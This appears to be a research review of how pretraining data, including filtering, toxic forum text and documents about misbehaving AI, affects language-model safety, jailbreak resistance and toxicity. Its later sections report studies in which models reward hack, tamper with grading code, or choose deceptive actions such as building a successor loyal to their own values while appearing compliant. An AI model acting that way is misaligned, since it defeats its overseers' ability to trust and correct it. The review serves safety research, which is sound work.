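*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result for filtering, but it combined filtering with several other measures. Together, these measures reduced the attack success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and kept only those that scored 0. They then added milder unsafe documents that a language model had rewritten with context and warnings. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into articles about ethics. They also inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to this marker.

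Maini and colleagues added the measures one at a time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus markers | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the result worse. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to the ethics articles, but its figures show larger gains from both the markers and the rewriting. The markers had to be present during pretraining, because a model first trained on them in fine-tuning still had a rate of about 30%.

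These numbers depend on the order in which the measures were added. None of the steps combines rewriting or refusals with unfiltered data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the filter helps once the other measures are in place.

The experiment mainly tests how well refusals survive further fine-tuning. All the models had gone through safety training, after which their attack success rates were close to zero. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and measured the rates in the table, including the 38.8%. The base models also differed, with rates of 44% for standard pretraining and 11% for the combined method.

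Capability hardly changed. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered data, 42.7% with filtered data and 42.9% when rewriting, refusals and ethics articles were added. The score on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but a model this small solves few of those problems.

Maini and colleagues think filtering backfired because a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues make a similar argument based on their experiment with toxic forum posts. This explanation is tentative because the evidence here is a five-point difference between two models, and the filter also changed which topics were in the training data.

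### Knowledge and willingness

Knowing how to grow a pathogen is different from being willing to explain it. A model can refuse a request that it could answer well, or agree to help and write nonsense. Of the tests above, WMDP checks whether a model can identify the right fact. Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates with a judge model that decides whether an answer is a clear example of the harmful behavior. The judge's instructions do not include checking whether the advice would work.

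A technical fact may appear in only a few documents. If a filter removes them, the model has few other ways to learn the fact, and fine-tuning on unrelated text won't supply it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the WMDP scores stayed the same. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on dangerous topics.

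A model learns to be willing to answer requests from a wide range of text, including forums, manuals and textbooks, and post-training strengthens this willingness. The model could extend it to harmful requests without having seen any. If so, filtering out harmful text removes some examples of harmful help but leaves the general willingness in place.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction to explain why their filter worked when those in earlier studies had not. They also retested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, scoring harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the filtered model scored 0.00 and the unfiltered one 0.16. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against 0.67. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the two were almost equal, at 0.56 and 0.55.

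This supports the hypothesis but does not isolate the filter's effect. Judging by its file name, the "filtered" model had also been through rewriting, refusal training and marker insertion. Both models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for large ones. The success of a filter for weapons knowledge is also not evidence that a similar filter will make a model less willing to cause harm. Filtering out stories about misbehaving AI, for example, is an attempt to change a model's disposition rather than its knowledge.

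### Unsafe behavior from safe data

Even a perfect filter can leave a model that behaves unsafely. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, where they could decide exactly what counted as harmful. The world contains invented relations between drugs and health outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. Training text can state each relation in either direction:

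| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B leads to heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | To lower blood pressure, use drug A | Heart failure can be caused by drug B |

Only the bottom-right kind counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to cause an injury. The top-right kind is an ordinary warning about side effects.

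Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text. After post-training, a model that had seen no harmful statements refused direct requests for ways to cause harm. But attacks that supplied the first word of its answer succeeded 30.6% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 43.2%. The model had learned from the warnings that drug B leads to heart failure, and from the safe examples how to reverse such a relation, which was enough to answer the harmful question.

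Replacing the harmful statements with safer versions still left the two attack rates high, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought both rates close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%, because the model lost much of its useful medical knowledge.

Two of these datasets had a harmful share of zero, yet one produced a model that often gave harmful answers under attack and the other produced one that almost never did. A forecast based only on the harmful share would therefore be the same for both. Predicting the difference would require information about the harmless data and about what a model can infer from it.

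A third dataset supports the same conclusion. Li, Tang and colleagues kept the filtered text, with the same share of harmful material, but inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage and added similar verdicts to the post-training data. The attack rates fell to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

MedSafetyWorld probably makes this kind of inference unusually easy, because its text comes from templates and the model sees many examples of the same simple reversal. Working out a weapons protocol from textbook chemistry takes far more steps, which may be why the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did so well. Those filters also removed a lot of surrounding biology, much as the strictest filter in MedSafetyWorld removed the side effects, but biology is a small enough part of the web that the loss was small. More capable models should be better at filling the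 gaps that filtering leaves. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### How much harmful text does a filter leave behind?

Filtering real web text never brings the harmful share to exactly zero. The remaining share depends on the prevalence *p* (the harmful share before filtering), the classifier's recall *R* (the fraction of harmful documents it removes), and its false-positive rate *F* (the fraction of harmless documents it removes).

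Residual share = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

If 2% of a million documents are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate removes 19,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents and 49,000 of the 980,000 harmless ones. Of the 932,000 documents that remain, 1,000, or 0.11%, are harmful. About 72% of the removed documents were harmless.

The next table keeps the prevalence and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only the recall.

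| Recall | Harmful documents left | Share of all documents removed | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 6.8% | 0.11% |
| 75% | 5,000 | 6.4% | 0.53% |
| 3% | 19,400 | 5.0% | 2.04% |

A developer can count the documents a filter removed, but that count is a poor guide to what share of the remaining documents is harmful. Between the first two rows, the count barely changes while the harmful share grows fivefold. In the last row, filtering slightly raises the harmful share because the filter removes harmless documents at a higher rate than harmful ones.

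These recall values are realistic. Maini and colleagues' classifier caught 95% of documents with any unsafe content, but when they set it to look for documents that were moderately unsafe or worse, it caught only 75% of them. A profanity checker caught 3% of the documents with unsafe content. *Deep Ignorance* used a dataset of 410 million pretraining documents. If 2% of a dataset that size were harmful, a filter with 95% recall would still leave in about 410,000 harmful documents.

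Developers usually don't know the true recall either. Maini and colleagues measured their filter's recall against labels from GPT-4o-mini, so any harmful document that both the filter and GPT-4o-mini missed counts as safe. Test documents can also differ from real pretraining documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large prompted model did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned one. But when they added the large model to the real filter as a second step after the small one, weapons knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones.

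Filters miss some kinds of harmful documents more often than others. For example, a classifier that relies on offensive words will remove insults but keep politely written fraud manuals. The remaining harmful text may therefore affect a model differently from the same amount of typical harmful text, so a dose curve measured on typical harmful text might not apply to it.

A developer can estimate the residual share by checking a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. At a residual share of 0.11%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 11 harmful documents, enough to place the true share between roughly 0.05% and 0.2%. The checking has to be very accurate, because a reviewer who wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless documents would add about 50 false positives to those 11.

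## Can some toxic pretraining data make the final model less toxic?

Every filter leaves some toxic text in the training data, and a small amount of it may help make the final model less toxic. Li and colleagues pretrained small models on mixtures of clean web text and toxic forum posts. After pretraining, the models trained on forum posts produced more toxic text than a cleanly trained model, but after preference training or steering they produced less. The benefit was large for some methods and very small for others. The lowest toxic share in the mixtures was 5%. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger model.

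### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Their clean text came from C4, which contains some toxic text of its own, and their toxic text came from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. They trained two models with different random seeds at each share and two more on C4 alone. The training sets ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and the 10% mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan.

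The tests used 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much a detoxification method damaged its general language ability.

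The researchers mainly used a form of steering called inference-time intervention. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in the head's activations that separates toxic from harmless text. They then pushed the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes toward the harmless side while the model wrote, using three different strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, a prompt asking for respectful answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

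### Higher toxicity before steering, lower toxicity after

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan.

| Method | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
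| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan posts made the model clearly worse on both tests. With any of the four interventions, the model trained with 4chan posts did better than the clean model. The steered models became less toxic as the 4chan share rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The exponential data-mixture law cannot produce this U-shaped curve.

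The results after fine-tuning are closer to what a developer would see, because most assistants go through fine-tuning and preference training, while steering is mainly a research technique.

| Share of 4chan | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Toxigen | 38.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | 29.7 | 19.9 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 16.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Toxigen | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
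| Supervised fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | 28.0 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The DPO figures are probably the best evidence in the paper. The dip is large on both tests, and the loss stays between 2.70 and 2.75, so the lower toxicity does not come from damaging the model. However, the clean model is a weak point of comparison. DPO lowered its Toxigen score only from 41.4 to 38.9, which suggests that this preference data taught it little about avoiding toxic language. Preference data aimed at toxicity might lower the clean model's score further and narrow the gap.

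After supervised fine-tuning, the dip was 1.8 points on Toxigen and 2.2 on the other test. Li and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures and did only two pretraining runs for each share of toxic data, so dips this small could be noise. The curves have the same shape on both tests, which makes noise a little less likely.

### Why toxic text might make a model easier to control

The proposed explanation is based on the idea that a neural network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes steering less precise because pushing the activations along one direction also moves them along every direction that overlaps with it.

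Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula uses the absolute value because features that point in opposite directions, such as politeness and rudeness, are just as hard to move separately as features that point the same way.

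Suppose a network must fit three features into two dimensions. If it spreads them evenly, their lines are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. It could also place two of them only 20 degrees apart and put the third at right angles to the line midway between them. The third feature then has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Steering along the third barely affects the other two, but steering along one of those two moves the model almost as far along the other.

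A model with more features than dimensions therefore can't give every feature its own direction. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). The hypothesis is that common features get the well-separated directions. In a model trained on clean text, toxicity is rare and may share a direction with an unrelated, more common concept, so strongly suppressing toxicity would also damage that concept. Adding toxic text would give toxicity its own direction.

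Li and colleagues tested the part about frequency in a toy experiment. They generated training data from three Markov chains, which are random processes that move between a fixed set of states. All three cycled through the same four states but by different rules, and each could produce four distinct sequences, so there were 12 features. The model was a tiny transformer with four layers and only four dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. The researchers made one chain rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models at each setting. As the rare chain became more common, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply toward the level of the other features, about 0.8.

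They then looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B, using probes on 8,960 labeled texts from Toxigen. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more than the average because steering uses only the best 30 of the 384 heads. They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, but so few words add little evidence.

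*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) provides independent support for the link between frequency and clear representation. It examines factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. At all stages of pretraining, the more often the two terms had appeared together in the data, the more linear the model's representation of the relation was. The evidence is correlational, and the result may not extend from factual relations to tone of voice.

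### Problems with the explanation

The experiments on Olmo-1B measured probe accuracy, so entanglement has to be inferred from it. That inference is uncertain because a probe can separate toxic from harmless text very accurately along a direction that also carries other information. The toy experiment measured overlap directly.

Steering also raised loss more in the 10% model than in the clean one. Medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 10% model and 0.12 in the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. If the 4chan data had given toxicity a more separate direction, steering at the same strength should have raised loss less. But the same nominal strength may shift one model more than another, which would explain both the larger rise in loss and some of the extra detoxification.

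The steering direction may capture more than toxicity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the target concept. The toxic examples in Toxigen are about demographic groups, so a probe trained on them might partly detect any mention of those groups, as well as hostility toward them. Steering along this direction would help most on Toxigen's own prompts, and the gains from 4chan data were indeed larger there than on Real Toxicity Prompts.

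Cleaner representations also don't explain why steered toxicity rises again at higher shares, because the models' ability to recognize toxic text kept improving up to a 25% share, well past the point where steered toxicity was lowest. A simple account is that final toxicity is the base model's toxicity multiplied by the fraction that post-training fails to remove. Going from 0% to 10% 4chan data raised base toxicity on Toxigen by 20%, from 41.4 to 49.5. But the fraction left after DPO fell from 94% to 55%, so final toxicity dropped from 38.9 to 27.5. If base toxicity keeps rising at higher shares while the remaining fraction levels off, final toxicity rises again.

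On this account, the best share of toxic data depends on the post-training method. If a method removed the same fraction of toxicity from every model, there would be no dip, and final toxicity would follow that of the base model. Li and colleagues describe 10% as a sweet spot only for models and datasets as small as theirs, and say that practitioners should determine the number by experiment.

### Comparing the models at equal cost

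In a lay summary for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues wrote that models trained with some toxic data do better overall, "maintaining their abilities while being safer". The most striking result, a toxicity score of 2.6 against 19.8 under strong steering, doesn't fit that description, because the 10% model's loss in that setting was 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model, or about 42% higher perplexity. A model that has lost some of its ability to write English may score low on toxicity because it no longer writes coherent insults.

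A fairer comparison matches the models by loss instead of by steering strength. With medium steering, the 10% model had a loss of 2.85, slightly better than the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 10% model was still much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Linear interpolation between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives it an estimated Real Toxicity Prompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models were practically equal on that test.

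The case for toxic data is stronger at low steering strengths. With weak steering, the 10% model had a loss of 2.65 and scored 16.3 on Toxigen and 20.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The clean model needed medium steering, at a loss of 2.72, to reach 20.4 on Real Toxicity Prompts, and it still scored 28.3 on Toxigen. The 10% model was also less toxic with the prompt, by 3 points on Toxigen and 6 on Real Toxicity Prompts, and both models had the same loss of 2.62.

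Weak steering of the 10% model also did better than two methods that label toxicity in the pretraining data. MEDA adds a numerical toxicity score to the text, and INST adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Users then prompt the model with the harmless label to request harmless output. MEDA and INST scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen and 28.3 and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. But these methods use prompting instead of steering, as well as labels instead of 4chan posts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 4chan posts contributed.

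Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a particular model comply, on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that 7.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 17 points, so the true difference could be zero. The strongly steered 10% model also had a much worse loss, so it may have given fewer harmful answers because it was less able to answer any request.

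### Extra tokens and missing small shares

Because the amount of C4 was constant, the models with more 4chan data also trained on more tokens. The 10% model trained on about 11% more text than the clean one. A control model trained on the same amount of extra harmless forum text would show whether the benefit came from toxicity, from informal conversation or just from longer training. Li and colleagues did compare models at equal numbers of training tokens, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rather than on toxicity. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.1% at 10% and 32.8% at 20%, so the 4chan data didn't appear to hurt general knowledge.

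The lowest nonzero share tested was 5%, so the results don't cover the smaller shares that matter most to developers. A straight line between the DPO results at 0% and 5% would put the Toxigen score at about 37.9 for a 1% share, one point better than the clean model. But the score could easily get worse at first. Suppose that 1% of 4chan data raised base toxicity by 3 points but was too little to give the model a better representation of toxicity. DPO would then still leave 94% of the toxicity in place, and the final score would be 41.7, worse than with clean data. The sharp drop in entanglement in the toy experiment is little evidence against this, because nothing connects that experiment's scale to percentages of web text.

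Experiments with image generators show that straight-line predictions can be misleading in this range. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on about 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones, and tested it mostly on adversarial prompts.

| Unsafe training images | 0% | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | 16.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 26.4% |

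A straight line between the results at 0% and 5% would predict 18.7% unsafe output at a share of 1.2%, an increase about half as large as the actual one. If the toxicity of language models rises this steeply at small shares, the improvement in control from toxic data would have to appear at equally small shares to compensate.

Friedrich and colleagues found no dip. They fine-tuned all their models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe images, and every model then produced more unsafe output. The gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points, but the cleaner model remained safer. This is evidence against a general rule that harmful training data makes a model safer after post-training. It is weaker evidence against the result for text, because the fine-tuning was meant to make images more attractive, not safer. The equivalent experiment would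 apply a method designed to suppress unsafe images and check whether it works better on the models trained on unsafe images.

### Can a model recognize toxicity without learning to write it?

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent test on language models in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took Olmo-1B shortly before the end of its pretraining and continued for about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The Reddit documents made up about 5% of the tokens, but much of their text was harmless. Only 34 million tokens, a little under 1% of the total, were in sentences that a toxicity classifier scored as definitely toxic. They ran each version three times.

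Ordinary training on this mixture produced a model that was better at recognizing toxic comments but also wrote significantly more toxic text than any of the others. Both effects match the base-model results of Li and colleagues, and the improved recognition also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that heavy filtering makes models worse at spotting toxicity. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues also ran the control that was missing from the 4chan experiment, training a version on only the harmless sentences from the same kind of Reddit documents. That version did not get better at recognizing toxicity, so informal forum language alone is not enough to improve recognition.

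They proposed keeping the toxic text but changing what the model learns from it. In the masked version, toxic tokens stay visible as context but do not count toward the loss. Understanding an insult still helps the model predict the harmless text that follows, but the model is not trained to produce the insult itself. A second version also penalizes the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability.

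Both versions recognized toxicity better than the model trained normally on the same documents, without writing more toxic text. Their loss on ordinary documents hardly changed. After instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, they still had the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity. So training normally on toxic text and then fine-tuning doesn't seem to have produced the least toxic model here. That fits the 4chan experiment, where supervised fine-tuning gave only a tiny benefit, while DPO and steering gave large ones.

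If 4chan data helps by giving the model a better internal representation of toxicity, masking might provide the same benefit without making the base model more toxic. In that case, adding raw toxic text would be a mistake. No one appears to have tested whether models trained with masking are also easier to steer or respond better to DPO, although the experiment would take far less compute than a new set of pretraining runs.

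### Safe-only pretraining at a larger scale

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models started on a mixture that included the interventions from *Safety Pretraining*, such as harmful documents rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals. The others started on only safe data and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training, or never switched. The model that never switched was the least safe base model under normal text generation. Sam and colleagues say this complements the 4chan result and Maini and colleagues' earlier finding that filtering alone raised the attack success rate. Several researchers worked on both this study and *Safety Pretraining*, so the two are not fully independent.

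This supports teaching a model something about harmful subjects, but not adding 4chan posts, because the safer models were trained on careful rewrites and refusals rather than raw abuse. They may have learned to refuse simply because their training data contained refusals. Separating these explanations would require comparing the safer models with ones trained on the same amount of unaltered harmful text.

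The timing results also complicate the argument from representations, because they show that a clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text is not enough to predict which model will resist attacks best. Models that had the interventions from the beginning separated the two kinds of text most cleanly, especially when the data included special markers for harmful passages. But when Sam and colleagues attacked the models with GCG while using those markers to avoid harmful continuations, the models that started the interventions after 20% or 60% of training held up much better. Under normal text generation, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted the attack.

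### Can filtering make control easier?

Removing some kinds of content from pretraining data seems to help later training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens from the pretraining data and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then taught the largest models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones.

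The model trained without medical tokens refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The two filters therefore had opposite effects on how well refusal training worked, so a forecast based on the share of medical text would need to account for the type of filter.

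The researchers argue that their result does not contradict the one for toxicity. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can learn to refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless text, so the model needs examples to learn to judge how they are used. In support of this, the researchers found that filtered models could tell medical from nonmedical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

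This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and willingness. Under that distinction, the U-shaped curve is no reason to keep weapons protocols in the training data. The curve may apply to tendencies other than toxicity, and researchers have reported a similar reversal after post-training for documents about misbehaving AI.

### Would the effect survive in a large model?

The explanation based on superposition suggests that the benefit could shrink with model size. With very many features, the formula for the lowest possible value of the largest entanglement approaches 1/√M, where *M* is the number of dimensions. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 dimensions would reduce this minimum from about 0.03 to 0.008. Real networks may not come near the minimum (the toy model's largest entanglement was 0.8 when 0.43 was possible), and larger models may also represent more features. But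 a wider model has more room to give a rare concept its own direction. In the medical filtering experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at recognizing medical text closed as the models grew.

Larger models also train on far more text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with a toxic share of 0.1% contains 15 billion toxic tokens, about seven times as many as the 10% mixture that produced the best steered model. If a model needs a certain number of examples to form a clear concept of toxicity, a heavily filtered modern corpus may already contain enough, and adding more would only make the base model more toxic. If the share matters instead, because toxicity competes with other features for room in the model, such a corpus could still contain too little.

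## Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

Text about misbehaving AI can make a model misbehave, at least on test questions that resemble the text. The effect depends heavily on when the text appears in training. In the main experiment, a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining and midtraining behaved better after post-training than a model trained on none. Models trained on about a tenth as many documents, but late in training, behaved worse. In a larger reasoning model, the documents had no consistent effect on realistic chat and agent tests.

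### From description to behavior

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. Post-training then teaches it to act as an AI assistant, and what it has already learned about AI assistants may shape how it behaves in that role. If much of its training text shows machines lying to their makers or resisting shutdown, the model may learn that AIs normally act this way and do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, following a 2025 essay by the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

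The hypothesis requires a model to turn descriptions into behavior, because an article claiming that AIs cheat may contain no example of cheating to copy. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of synthetic documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described Claude as never doing it. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used terms related to reward hacking about equally often.

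In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. One of the smaller models showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviors, such as deception and tampering with the code that graded the model's answers. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some were too small to be significant. But the documents can still affect a model's later behavior even when post-training
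 has made the misbehavior rare. In another experiment, all the models showed very little reward-seeking after fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded cheating, the models that had seen the pro-hacking documents became much more reward-seeking than the others.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that text about misbehaving AI can make models misbehave, but argues that this usually requires extremely salient text and little later training against the behavior. Web text about AI does not stand out in pretraining, so on this view it should have little effect.

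### The pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis from the start of pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary data and another on data without most text about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about aligned AI for one model and misaligned AI for the other. These documents made up about 1% of tokens in both stages.

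The researchers started with the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. Other language models then wrote synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers, film summaries and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. Another 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents. These held-out questions test only whether the effect spreads to similar questions, because they have the same format and author as the others.

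The table gives the misalignment rates before and after post-training, without a system prompt in the second case.

| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Plus misaligned documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
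| Plus aligned documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

In the base models, misaligned documents raised the rate on matched questions from 45% to 51% and left the rate on held-out questions at 40%. Aligned documents lowered the two rates to 9% and 6%, and filtering lowered them to 31% and 22%.

The two highest rates, 45% and 51%, are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so its 45% may partly reflect a failure to weigh the options. The rise to 51% in the other model doesn't show that it preferred misaligned actions.

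The blocklist caught even technical articles on machine learning and any page that named a major AI company, so the lower rate after filtering could come from removing negative portrayals or from removing almost everything the model would have known about AI. On a personality test, the filtered base model gave answers closer to chance than the unfiltered one, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

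### The reversal after post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterward, the model with misaligned documents chose the misaligned action on 27% of matched questions, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. On held-out questions, the rates were 19% and 29%. The order was the same with each of the three system prompts.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxic forum posts. This explanation is uncertain because Tice and colleagues' post-training data contained little that would directly correct the behavior they tested. The safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and requests for dangerous help, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behavior.

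Some of the improvement also came before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model trained with misaligned documents dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents was the same as in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in the setup and can't explain the drop. Midtraining added many multiple-choice questions, but the other models saw those too.

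The eight-point gap between the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents could also be due to chance differences between their pretraining runs. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, so there was only one run per dataset. The unfiltered model came from an earlier run for *Deep Ignorance*, while the model with misaligned documents had its own run. The published error ranges cover only variation in the wording and order of the questions.

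A comparison between system prompts gives the original hypothesis some support. Adding "You are an AI assistant" raised the post-trained unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% on matched questions and from 29% to 39% on held-out ones, while the filtered model's rates changed by only about one percentage point. One would expect this difference if web text had taught the unfiltered model to associate AI assistants with misbehavior. But the same prompt made no difference to the model trained with misaligned documents throughout, which should have had the strongest association.

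### When the harm persisted

The harm did persist through post-training when the documents came late. Tice and colleagues trained one model on misaligned documents only during midtraining, where they made up 1% of tokens. They introduced the documents to another model only after midtraining, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the documents.

| When the model saw misaligned documents | Tokens of documents | Base model, matched | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
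|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

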